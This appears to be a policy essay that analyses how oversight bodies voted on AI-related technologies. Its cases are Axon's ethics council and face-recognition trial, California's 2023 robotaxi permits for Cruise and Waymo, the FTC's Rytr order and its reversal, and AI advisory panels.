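In September 2022 Axon replaced its ethics board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* lists eight American and seven British members and calls the council independent. But an Axon executive led it, according to The Markup, whereas Friedman had chaired the old board. The council reviews a limited number of early-stage products each year. The old board had not reviewed every product either, but Axon had promised to consult it before launching any that raised ethical concerns.

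The new membership meets one of the demands in the 2018 letter. It includes two people who have been in prison and a mother who lost her son to gun violence, as well as academics and a specialist in digital policing. Members like these may notice harms that a board of lawyers and engineers would miss. It is harder to know what they advise. Axon has published a report on the council's work in 2023, but that year it declined to let The Markup interview any members.

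In December 2025 Axon returned to face recognition. About 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, began testing body-worn cameras that compared faces with a watch list of 7,065 people who were wanted on serious warrants or whom police considered dangerous. The officers received no alerts during the trial, because trained colleagues checked possible matches later.

Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, argued that facial recognition had become much more accurate, that rules for its use were clearer and that police forces elsewhere were already adopting it. He called the trial research and "not a launch", and said Axon was drawing on insights from its new council, but did not say whether the council had supported the trial. He credited Axon with the 2019 decision and did not mention the board that recommended it.

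The trial did not necessarily break the 2019 commitment, since Axon had ruled out face matching only "at this time" and the board had expected to look at it again. But that board no longer existed to judge whether Axon had met its conditions. On the evidence in Sentinel Colorado, which carried an Associated Press report on the trial, and in Smith's post, Axon had met them only in part:

| The board's condition in 2019 | Position in December 2025 |
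|---|---|
| Far greater accuracy | Smith said accuracy had improved significantly, and Friedman asked Axon to publish its evaluations |
| Equal performance across groups | Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle can reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people |
| Evidence of real benefits | Axon was running the trial partly to find out |
| Open, democratic approval | The public learned of the trial on 2 December, the day Axon and the police announced it |

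Friedman supported a pilot in principle but objected to how this one came about. "They found an agency willing to go ahead," he said. A supplier with many possible customers needs only one of them to agree. If twenty police forces each had a 10 per cent chance of accepting a trial, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would accept would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. The most permissive force can therefore decide where a technology gets its first test, even if nearly all the others would refuse.

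Ryan Calo, a law professor who was one of the nine, told The Markup in 2023 that "law needs to be a backstop" when companies set ethical advice aside. In Edmonton, Alberta's privacy commissioner warned that the police did not have approval for the trial, and the police replied that the law only required them to submit an assessment of its effects on privacy. The commissioner's office received that assessment on the day of the announcement. The city's police commission had reviewed the plan in September and raised no objection, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. A fault stopped the matching for a week, and the police asked for three more weeks to make up for it. In spring 2026 the police commission's chair was still expecting a police report on the results and said no further step would come before it.

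## California's vote on driverless taxis in 2023

A company that wants to sell driverless taxi rides in California needs permits from two state agencies, whereas Axon needed only one willing police force to try out face recognition. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which has a single director, decides whether the cars are fit for public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which has five members, decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. On 10 August 2023 the commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo sell driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco, at any hour.

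The commissioners voted in public and by name, unlike the overseers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Axon. The governor appoints them to staggered six-year terms with state Senate approval. The legislature can remove them for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption, but only by a two-thirds vote of both houses, according to Ballotpedia's *California Public Utilities Commission*.

### What the companies asked for

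Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had held a permit to sell driverless rides since June 2022. The permit covered 30 cars on selected streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles per hour and not in heavy rain or fog. In December 2022 Cruise asked to serve the whole city at all hours. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, could charge for a ride only if a safety driver was in the car.

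Waymo and Cruise could already give free driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any time (CPUC, 2023), so a no vote would have left their driverless cars on the streets. The city mainly worried about how many more cars would follow once the rides earned money. Cruise had permission for 303 cars in San Francisco, and its chief executive had just told investors that the city could handle several thousand. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023), replied that the city would have to explain why charging fares would by itself cause an expansion.

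Under rules the commission adopted in 2020, a company qualified if it had the DMV's permit and a complete and reasonable plan for keeping passengers safe. The rules set no standard for the cars' past performance and no limit on their number. San Francisco proposed compromises, such as keeping the cars out of downtown and off the roads at peak hours, or letting the fleets grow in steps. In CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), which approved Cruise's request, the commission refused to consider such limits because the DMV had authority over the cars' technical safety. This left the members with something close to the take-it-or-leave-it proposal in Romer and Rosenthal's model, except that their own commission had restricted the options in its 2020 vote.

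### Fire engines and four collisions

Over a year and a half, San Francisco's fire department had logged 55 incidents in which driverless cars got in its way, for instance by nearly hitting firefighters or blocking fire engines inside their stations. The city also reported 92 unplanned stops, most of them by Cruise cars, that people had called 911 about between late May and December 2022. The commission agreed that such incidents were hazardous, but called them "anecdotes" and did not think they justified changing the draft resolution.

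It also rejected the city's analysis of crashes, which suggested that Cruise cars injured people much more often than average human drivers did. The analysis apparently rested on four collisions in about 790,000 miles. Three of the four happened with a safety driver in the car, and in three of the four another road user rear-ended the Cruise vehicle.

Four collisions in 790,000 miles is a rate of 5.1 per million miles. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere between 1.4 and 13. The commission was therefore right that the figures could not show Cruise to be dangerous, but they also could not show it to be safe. In its slides for the meeting, CPUC (2023) described the effects on safety as "uncertain at this time". John Reynolds, a commissioner who voted yes, said that "we do not yet have the data to judge" the cars against human drivers.

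The commission used an approval rule, but it expected the city to prove the cars were dangerous rather than the companies to prove they were safe. Because there was so little evidence, the burden of proof mattered more than the rule for ties.

### Three votes to one

The commissioners voted after six and a half hours of public comment. Mission Local (2023) lists Darcie Houck, John Reynolds and the commission's president, Alice Reynolds, in favour, and Genevieve Shiroma against. Karen Douglas was absent. The two Reynoldses are not related. The commission voted on each company separately and divided the same way both times.

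Shiroma asked her colleagues to wait until 1 November because she wanted the companies to explain specifically how they would keep their cars from interfering at emergencies. The majority gave more procedural reasons. According to Consumer Watchdog (2023), a campaign group that opposed the expansion, Alice Reynolds said the resolutions met the commission's requirements, and Houck pointed out that the DMV could still revoke a permit if something went wrong.

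### Whether two votes would have been enough

If any one of the three supporters had voted no, the result would have been 2–2 and the permits would have failed. Each of the three was therefore pivotal, including John Reynolds, who had been a lawyer at Cruise until 2021.

A 2014 vote shows how the commission treats ties. It voted 3–2 to recommend that the federal government regulate internet providers like telephone companies. About an hour later, Carla Peterman withdrew her yes vote in the hope of eventual unanimity, as Blum (2014) recounts in *How the CPUC's regulate ISPs as common carriers, oops, never mind drama*. That left the vote tied at 2–2, so the item did not pass. Eggerton reported in *CPUC Title II Comments on Hold* that the commission put it on hold at her request.

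It is harder to determine what would have happened in 2023 if John Reynolds had recused himself, leaving two votes to one. Public.Law's *Public Utilities Code section 310* sets the quorum at a majority of the commissioners, or three of the five, but does not set a quota.

Delaney (1979), in *Participation in a Decision when Board Member was not at the Hearing*, advised another five-member state board that under California's general rule, a motion needs only a majority of the number of members required for a quorum, unless a law or regulation provides otherwise. With a quorum of three, that means two votes. For the state's Energy Commission, *Ca. Pub. Res. Code § 25209* expressly requires three votes for any business. Legislators would have had less reason to include that requirement if every five-member body already needed three votes.

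A separate provision suggests that a 2–1 vote might have failed. When a law gives joint authority to three or more officials, Casemine's *Cal. Code of Civil Procedure § 15* (2016) assigns it to "a majority of them", which could mean three of the five commissioners. None of these texts is specifically about the CPUC, so the question remains open, but Delaney's rule makes it somewhat more likely that a 2–1 vote would have passed.

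| Situation | Vote | If three votes are required | If two can be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 3–1 | Passes | Passes |
| John Reynolds votes no | 2–2 | Fails | Fails |
| John Reynolds recuses himself | 2–1 | Fails | Passes |
| He recuses himself, Douglas attends and votes yes | 3–1 | Passes | Passes |
| He recuses himself, Douglas attends and votes no | 2–2 | Fails | Fails |
| All five vote, Douglas against | 3–2 | Passes | Passes |

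Douglas could not have changed the result by attending, since the three supporters were enough. If John Reynolds had stepped aside, however, she might have had the deciding vote. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers called her a wildcard and a possible second vote for the city.

### A former Cruise lawyer on the commission

John Reynolds started working for the commission in 2013 and for Cruise in 2019, where he became managing counsel. Governor Gavin Newsom appointed him a commissioner in December 2021. He did not vote on driverless cars during his first year. Cruise applied to expand a week before that year ended, though nothing suggests it timed the application to suit him.

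State law bars commissioners from having an official relation to a company they regulate or a financial interest in it, according to Justia's *Public Utilities Code Section 301-327* (2010). But Bob Stern, who helped write California's main political ethics law, told Mission Local that Reynolds's past job had barred him from voting for only one year and that he was legally free to vote.

His critics thought he should do more than the law required. Aaron Peskin, the president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, urged him to withdraw, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. After Cruise lost its permit, Teamsters (2023), a union that represents drivers, demanded his resignation. The union argued that as Cruise's lead attorney he had almost certainly known about the company's problems. If so, he knew things that his colleagues and the public did not, and perhaps could not share them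 because of his duties to a former client. He might also have found it hard to judge people he had recently worked with, even if he had no money at stake.

Reynolds said he was using his "familiarity with this emerging technology". Regulators need people who understand the industries they oversee, and few lawyers in 2021 knew driverless cars well. He also voted for Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, which is evidence against his simply doing his old employer a favour. But both companies gained from a permissive commission, so that vote does not rule out sympathy for the industry as a whole.

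If the commission needs three votes, recusal would have had the same effect as voting no, so it would not have been neutral either. A better solution was to postpone the item until Douglas could attend and have Reynolds recuse himself. Four members with no ties to either company would then have made the decision, with a delay of a few weeks.

The governor evidently did not hold the episode against Reynolds. CalMatters (2026) reported that Newsom had promoted him to president of the commission, starting in March 2026.

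### A result visible weeks ahead

An outsider had good reasons to expect approval. The commission's staff had circulated draft resolutions in May, and the draft of CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) proposed approving Waymo's application at a meeting on 29 June. Of the 30 timely comments on the Cruise draft, 27 supported it.

The commission's voting record supported the same prediction. CPUC's *Results of Commission Meeting* (2023) shows the same five commissioners approving all eight items from 18 to 25 by 5–0 at the April 2023 meeting. At the August meeting, they put 27 items on a list to pass together. Most of these items were routine, so the record is weaker evidence about a disputed permit. Still, a forecaster who always guessed that the commission would follow its staff would have been right in this case too.

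The two postponements were harder to interpret, since they might have meant that the commissioners had doubts or only that the staff needed time to answer the city. But the draft still recommended approval after each delay, and the 2020 rules gave a commissioner with doubts few grounds for refusing.

Shiroma's dissent would have been harder to predict. She was the commissioner assigned to the matter, so an outsider might have expected her colleagues to follow her lead. Suppose the outsider had known that she would vote no, and had given each of the three eventual supporters a 95 per cent chance of voting yes and Douglas a 50 per cent chance. With all five present, the probability of approval would have been 0.93. With Douglas away, all three supporters had to vote yes, which lowered the probability to 0.86, so approval was still predictable but less secure than a 3–1 vote might suggest.

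### The collision and the suspension

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco, and a Cruise taxi then struck her. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It declared the cars unsafe for the public and accused Cruise of misrepresenting information about their safety. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed DMV staff the day after the collision ended when the taxi first stopped, and officials learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had shown them the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Later that year, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a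 false report about the collision.

Under the commission's rules, a company that loses its DMV permit automatically loses its right to carry passengers. The DMV therefore undid the 3–1 vote without any commissioner changing sides. Houck had been right that the department could step in, but it did so only after someone was badly hurt. In December Cruise laid off 900 people, about a quarter of its staff, as Local News Matters reported in *Cruise lays off 900 workers amid mounting criticism of autonomous driving company* (2023).

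Shiroma had asked for a delay until 1 November, which turned out to be eight days after the suspension. If one of the three supporters had agreed with her, the commission would have returned to the question knowing about the collision, and Cruise would no longer have qualified. But a delay might not have prevented the collision, because Cruise could have kept running free driverless rides during it. Shiroma also had not predicted this kind of failure. She was worried about cars obstructing firefighters, whereas Cruise lost its permit over what its car did after a crash and how the company described it.

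### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

The same vote looks much better in Waymo's case. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported that November. The distance was about 340 times that in San Francisco's analysis of Cruise, so chance can't explain the difference in crashes. Waymo chose the comparison and did the analysis itself, but an error would have to be very large to reverse the result. If Waymo's cars replaced human drivers on those trips, keeping the cars off the road would probably have led to more injuries.

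None of this was known in August 2023, so it can't show that the commissioners judged the evidence well. The same three commissioners voted, for the same reasons, to approve both a company that turned out to be safe and one that lost its permit within eleven weeks. The city's report that most of the unplanned stops involved Cruise was an early sign of a difference between the two companies. That sign was weak without figures for how far each company had driven, and the commission could have asked for those figures before it voted.

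Crash statistics also leave out some of the behaviour that worried the city, such as blocking a fire engine without hitting anything. The DMV's next major intervention concerned similar dangers. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Highway 101, south of San Francisco, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV considered Waymo's earlier corrective measures inadequate because its cars kept entering construction zones, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident had caused no collisions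 or injuries.

Both sides can be right, because a good average over millions of miles, mostly at lower speeds, is weak evidence of how a car will behave when it meets road workers on a freeway. The restriction was also much narrower than Cruise's suspension, since Waymo could continue on city streets. But its effects reached beyond California, as Waymo paused freeway driving everywhere it had offered it, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

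### Five commissioners or one director

The DMV restricted Waymo six days after the construction-zone incident and suspended Cruise 22 days after the collision, while the commission took almost eight months to decide on Cruise's request. An emergency halt ought to be quicker than a new permit, but the commission would also find it harder to move fast. It normally has to give the public 30 days to review a draft resolution, and its next meeting after the August vote was three weeks away. A single director doesn't have to wait for a quorum and can't be outvoted or tied.

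Speed is most useful when a product is already in use and people may get hurt while officials deliberate. It is less useful for an initial approval, where several members may notice problems that one would miss. The commissioners probably gained less from deciding as a group than fully independent members would have, because they all worked from the same staff draft. Still, Shiroma identified a gap in the evidence that her colleagues were willing to overlook, and she recorded it in her dissent.

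The commission was also easier to predict, since anyone could read the draft three months before the vote. Nobody outside the DMV could have known the date or scope of the freeway ban in advance, though Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had already halted freeway rides once that year over safety problems. The difference in predictability will be larger when the politics change, because the new governor who takes office in January 2027 can replace the DMV's director immediately but must wait for commissioners' terms to end before replacing a majority of them.

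The two agencies are closer on accountability. If the DMV makes a mistake, the public knows whom to blame, and the governor can dismiss that person. Three commissioners shared responsibility for the August 2023 decision, and each could point to the DMV, which had approved the cars first. But residents could address the commissioners before the vote, hear their reasons and watch them vote. The DMV held no such hearing before it barred Waymo from the freeways, and it announced the ban on 17 November, six days after the ban took effect.

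## The US Federal Trade Commission and the Rytr order

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces national laws against deceptive and anticompetitive business practices. For ninety years, presidents generally had to wait for commissioners' terms to end before replacing them, much as California's governor must with members of the utilities commission. In December 2024 the FTC barred a small company called Rytr from offering an AI tool that wrote product reviews, and a year later it cancelled the ban. The commissioners cited no new evidence about the tool, but only one of the five people who made the first decision took part in the second.

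### Five seats and two defaults

The president appoints the five commissioners, with the Senate's consent, to staggered seven-year terms. No more than three may come from the same party. The president's party typically has three seats and the other party two, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. The president chooses the chair from the members. The 1914 law that created the commission let the president remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

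The commission decides by majority vote and often ends a case with a consent order, a settlement in which a company accepts binding restrictions instead of fighting the charge. The commissioners vote once to file the complaint and publish the proposed settlement, and vote again to make it final after a public comment period. Rytr neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to Nelson Mullins' *Rytr or Wrong*.

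Because the FTC does not license AI products, a product stays on the market unless a majority votes to act against it. The commission therefore works under a halting rule, and a tie favours the company. Once an order is final, the default reverses, and the ban stays in force until a majority votes to lift it.

### A tool for writing reviews

Rytr offered subscribers more than 40 AI writing tools for texts such as emails, song lyrics and job descriptions. One of them, "Testimonial & Review", drafted product reviews from a few keywords or a product's name. For $29 a month, a subscriber could generate unlimited reviews. The FTC alleged that the drafts contained specific details unrelated to the user's input, so they would almost certainly be false if the user published them.

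The complaint's best evidence was how heavily some people used the tool. According to its figures, which Holyoak (2024) repeats in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 draft reviews, 114 more than 1,000 and 630 more than 100. Even if these groups overlap, they generated at least 380,000 drafts in total. Rytr offered up to three versions of each review, but 10,000 drafts would still take over 3,300 requests, far more than anyone would need to review products they had used.

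The majority accused Rytr of two violations. The first was supplying the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. This charge rests on a 1922 Supreme Court case about a company that falsely labelled its clothes as wool. The company argued that it had deceived nobody, since the shops that bought the clothes knew the labels were false. The Court held it responsible because it had given the shops the means to deceive their customers. The second charge was that Rytr's service was unfair, because it was likely to harm consumers and had little or no legitimate use.

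The commission published the complaint and proposed order on 25 September 2024. The three Democrats, Lina Khan (the chair), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, voted for them, and the two Republicans, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, voted against. National Law Review confirms the 3–2 count. The commission approved the final order on 16 December, with both Republicans dissenting again. Each Democrat was therefore pivotal. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the ban was due to last 20 years. It had little immediate effect on Rytr, which had already withdrawn the tool.

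### The dissents

Courts had mostly applied the 1922 theory to products that deceive by their nature, such as mislabelled art, and to misleading sales material. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that Rytr's tool was neither, because people could use it to write honest reviews as well as false ones. He thought the supplier of such a tool should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use it to deceive. Otherwise, he argued, the makers of pencils, printers and word processors would be breaking the law too. He also thought it was too early to regulate AI aggressively, and that punishing a company for a product that helps people write could endanger free speech.

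Holyoak focused on the unfairness charge, which requires a likely and substantial injury that the product's benefits do not outweigh. The complaint did not identify any published reviews. A draft could save an honest customer time or remind them of something worth mentioning, such as a dog shampoo's effect on shedding. Holyoak also objected to the commission's habit of using settlements to advance legal theories that a court would probably reject.

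The dissenters were right that the majority had not shown that any draft reached a consumer. But it is hard to find an innocent explanation for the heaviest use. Holyoak herself conceded in a footnote that several of the complaint's examples would probably have been fake reviews if anyone had posted them. A limit on the number of reviews each subscriber could generate would have dealt with the heaviest users without affecting the rest. The Democrats had three votes, so they did not need to offer this compromise.

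### How the majority disappeared

President Trump made Ferguson chair on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Khan resigned a few weeks later, as former chairs customarily do, which left two Democrats and two Republicans. In March Trump dismissed Slaughter and Bedoya. He wrote to them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, which is not one of the grounds for removal in the 1914 law. Mark Meador, another Republican, later joined the commission, and Holyoak left before the end of the year.

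The table shows what would have happened to a motion to cancel the Rytr order at each stage if everyone who had voted on the order had kept the same opinion.

| Date | Had voted for the order | Had voted against it | New member | Motion to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Khan, Slaughter, Bedoya | Ferguson, Holyoak | None | Fails 2–3 |
| After Khan's resignation | Slaughter, Bedoya | Ferguson, Holyoak | None | Fails 2–2 |
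| After the March dismissals | None | Ferguson, Holyoak | None | Passes 2–0 |
| September 2025 | None | Ferguson, Holyoak | Meador | Passes, however Meador votes |
| December 2025 | None | Ferguson | Meador | Passes only if Meador agrees |

Slaughter and Bedoya sued. Bedoya later dropped out of the case to look for other work, according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*. A federal judge ruled for Slaughter in July 2025, but in September the Supreme Court let her removal stand until it had heard the case. She was therefore out of office when the commission returned to Rytr.

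### The order of December 2025

On 22 December 2025, Ferguson and Meador voted 2–0 to cancel the ban. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, they reasoned that the complaint had not described a violation of the law. In their view, a ban that corrected no violation did nothing for consumers and could only burden innovation. They did not estimate that burden.

The law allows the commission to reopen a final order if the facts or the law have changed, or if the public interest requires it. Ferguson and Meador relied on the public interest. Their legal argument closely follows the 2024 dissents, and they quote Ferguson's list of pencils, printers and other innocent products.

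They also cited the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told the FTC to review all its final orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". According to Inside Privacy, this was the first time the commission had acted on the plan. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* adds that the plan told the FTC to review investigations begun under President Biden.

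The plan probably affected the timing of the decision more than its outcome. Opponents of the Rytr order had controlled the commission since March 2025 but did not act on it until five months after the plan appeared. The White House thus had some control over the agenda without having a vote. But Ferguson had reached his conclusion ten months before the plan existed, and the commission could reopen the case without an instruction from the president.

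Rytr consented to the cancellation, as it had consented to the ban, so nobody defended the order in the proceeding. No court has ruled on either decision. Holyoak's complaint that settlements let commissioners avoid testing their legal theories in court therefore also applies to the reversal.

### What the dissents predicted

The dissents were public fifteen months before the reversal, and Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reported that they had foreshadowed it. In terms of the median voter theorem, the median commissioner in 2024 was a Democrat who supported the order. After March 2025, every remaining member had opposed it in writing, so a forecaster only had to predict whether they would choose to reopen the case.

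Ferguson's Rytr dissent was a better guide than party alone to which orders would survive. The commission had accused DoNotPay, on the same day as Rytr, of deceiving customers about what its AI service could do, and Ferguson supported that case in a footnote to the dissent. In December 2025 he and Meador cited the DoNotPay order as an example of the enforcement they meant to continue. Someone who expected Republicans to cancel whatever the Democratic majority had done would have been wrong about that order. Scores built from judges' votes cannot show which orders are at risk in a new case, because they place people on a line without recording their reasons.

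By December, however, the dissents no longer guaranteed the result. With only two members, a 1–1 tie would have kept the ban, so Meador, who had not been on the commission in 2024, was pivotal. Suppose a forecaster had given Ferguson and Holyoak each a 95 per cent chance of voting to cancel the order, and Meador an 80 per cent chance, all independently. With all three voting, the probability of a majority for cancellation would have been 0.98. After Holyoak left, it fell to 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76.

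One successful forecast is also limited evidence, especially since people looked back at these dissents because the commission had reversed the order. A proper test would count how many of the orders that the two Republicans opposed in 2024 survived. Commissioners may leave an order they dislike in place, for instance because the company has already adapted to it or because frequent reversals would make future settlements less credible.

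### Where the parties agreed

DoNotPay is the clearest example of an AI case on which Democrats and Republicans agreed. Both were willing to punish a company for lying about its own product, but they disagreed about holding a company responsible for lies its customers might tell using the product.

The commission's inquiry into companion chatbots is weaker evidence of agreement between the parties. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of such chatbots on children and teenagers. Nextgov's *FTC orders leading AI companies to detail chatbot safety measures* (2025) gives the vote as 3–0. Trump had already dismissed both Democrats, so all three votes came from Republicans. Democrats might well have supported the inquiry, but the vote is not evidence that they would have.

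The all-Republican commission has continued to bring cases about deceptive AI claims. In August, the FTC (2026) announced that Cox Media Group and two other firms must pay a total of $930,000 to settle charges that they deceived customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". Readers of Ferguson's footnote on DoNotPay could have expected such cases.

### Where the dissents misled

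Other actions in 2026 would have been harder to foresee. In July the commission proposed a policy statement on the accuracy of AI systems. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the commission warned companies they may deceive consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's answers to comply with laws in Colorado and other states. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) connects the proposal to complaints of political bias. Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) objects that the commission is presenting control over the politics of AI answers as consumer protection.

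Ferguson could reply that he has always supported action against deception, and that a company deceives its users if it secretly changes answers it has promised will be accurate. But in 2024 he wrote that Congress had not given the FTC power to regulate AI, and warned about dangers to free speech. A forecaster who read those passages as his general philosophy would probably not have expected him to lead a commission that proposed rules of thumb for what chatbots may tell people.

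The commission has also begun investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It opened the investigation in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises reports by CBS News and ABC News. Neither report identified the conduct under investigation. The investigation fits Ferguson's dissent well if the commission is looking for false statements about safety, but if it is trying to hold the companies responsible for what other people do with their models, he has moved some way towards the theory he rejected in 2024.

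His public remarks don't settle this. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that in September he questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so they can agree on limits to AI development. His remarks suggest that he distrusts the companies, but they don't show which legal theory he would use against them.

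### The president's power to remove members

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice Roberts held that the FTC exercises executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president, so the president may remove its members for any reason. The ruling overturned a 1935 decision in favor of a commissioner whom Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed. The six Republican appointees formed the majority and the three Democratic appointees dissented, so no justice was pivotal.

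Roberts's practical argument is that presidential control makes the commission accountable to voters. They cannot dismiss a commissioner, but they know whom to blame for the commission's mistakes if the president controls it. He also doubted that such agencies had ever been free of politics, since members whom the president cannot remove tend to depend more on Congress. The Rytr order somewhat supports his argument, because three commissioners imposed a 20-year ban by a one-vote margin about six weeks after their party lost the presidential election.

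Justice Sotomayor answered in her dissent that the president already had considerable influence over the commission. He chose the chair, could shape the budget and could remove members who neglected their duties, and the FTC's priorities had shifted from one administration to the next. She thought Congress was entitled to balance that influence against continuity and impartiality. Without limits on removal, she warned, a president could use an agency to punish enemies and do favours for allies. A commission that can investigate OpenAI and Anthropic could, for example, be lenient with whichever company pleased the White House. Nothing published about the present investigation suggests that this has happened.

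Fixed terms made the commission only moderately steadier. With five seats and seven-year terms, one term ends about every 17 months. A new president who inherits a 3–2 majority of the other party needs to gain only one seat. Khan's resignation would have given Trump that seat even if he had dismissed nobody. Ferguson, Holyoak and Meador could then have outvoted Slaughter and Bedoya 3–2 and cancelled the Rytr order.

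The dismissals did make it easier for the commission to reverse the order. If Slaughter and Bedoya had still been commissioners in December 2025 and had stood by their votes, Holyoak's departure would have produced a 2–2 tie and the ban would have survived. Ferguson would have had to hold the vote before Holyoak left or wait for the Senate to confirm another Republican. The old rules would therefore have delayed the reversal, or made him plan for it, but not prevented it.

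Members of the minority party are useful even when they are outvoted. In 2024 the dissenters exposed the gap in the evidence against Rytr. In 2025 Ferguson and Meador acknowledged the allegation that some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews, but dismissed it because the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew, or should have known, of any deception. No Democrat was left on the commission to answer them, or to argue for narrowing the ban instead of cancelling it. Having no Democrats also makes the commission harder to predict. If a Democratic president appoints a new majority, outsiders will have no dissents from 2025 and 2026 to help them judge which of the present commission's decisions it is likely to undo.

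### What remains of the balance

The law still limits each party to three members, but it does not reserve any seats for the opposition. A president can comply by leaving the other two seats empty. Sotomayor pointed out that he could also dismiss members until only the chair was left. The commission would then have a single head, as California's Department of Motor Vehicles does.

The Senate must still approve new members. In November 2026 Trump nominated Chris Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection work, for an empty seat. According to *Trump’s latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing* (Godoy, 2026), Mufarrige would be the third Republican, and the administration wants him confirmed before Democrats take control of Congress in January. Alston & Bird reports that he publicly defended the Rytr reversal, arguing that the law does not condemn a technology merely because someone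 might misuse it. His vote in a similar case would therefore be easy to predict.

A hostile Senate can refuse such nominees, but it cannot stop the current members from acting, since two were enough to cancel the Rytr order. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests two remedies. Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, which would let the Senate halt the commission by not confirming new members. It could also require more than a simple majority for each decision, so the president's party would need a vote from the other side.

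The second remedy would work only if Congress required a fixed number of votes. If the rule were two thirds of those voting, the 2–0 vote on Rytr would still have passed. If it were four votes out of five seats, no party could act alone, because none may hold more than three. The president could still dismiss his opponents, but this would paralyse the commission instead of giving him control of it.

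A four-vote rule would also have stopped the original Rytr order, which had only three supporters. The Democrats would have had to offer Holyoak or Ferguson a narrower order to get a fourth vote, and its wider support would have made it more likely to survive the change of president. If neither had accepted, the tool would not have been banned. Congress might struggle to adopt such a rule. Justice Gorsuch, in a separate opinion in Slaughter's case, expected presidents to veto attempts to take these powers back, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

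## Advisory panels for government: West Midlands Police and the European Union

The FTC's votes bind companies, so a four-vote rule would change what happens to those companies. Two other public panels that deal with AI can only advise. West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham, consults a small ethics committee about its data and AI projects. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of the most capable models, consults a scientific panel of sixty experts. Both authorities can ignore the advice, as Axon's chief executive did, so it matters who shapes the advice and who receives it, as well as how the members vote.

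### How consensus moves the deciding role

Suppose nine advisers discuss a new policing tool. Two would approve it as it stands, two want minor changes, three want major changes and two would reject it. In a series of majority votes, the median member would get major changes. If all nine must agree, any of them can hold out, and the result depends on who gives way first. This favours the most insistent member over the median one. A persistent member with mild doubts may therefore have more influence than a member with strong doubts who dislikes conflict.

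Without a count of votes, other people gain influence too. The chair has to judge when the group has agreed, and on what. Whoever drafts the advice chooses wording that takes the others effort to change. An official who receives a list of suggestions, without being told how many members backed each one, has more freedom to choose among them.

Full agreement also becomes rare as a panel grows. If each member has a 10 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others, nine members all agree 39 per cent of the time, and sixty members all agree 0.2 per cent of the time. A panel of dozens therefore has to vote, treat silence as consent or leave most of the work to a few members.

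### The West Midlands committee

The West Midlands committee began work in 2019. It gives independent advice to the chief constable, who runs the force, and to the police and crime commissioner, the elected official who oversees it (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, *West Midlands Police's Ethics Committee Terms of Reference*, 2019). The force's Data Analytics Lab builds most of the tools the committee reviews.

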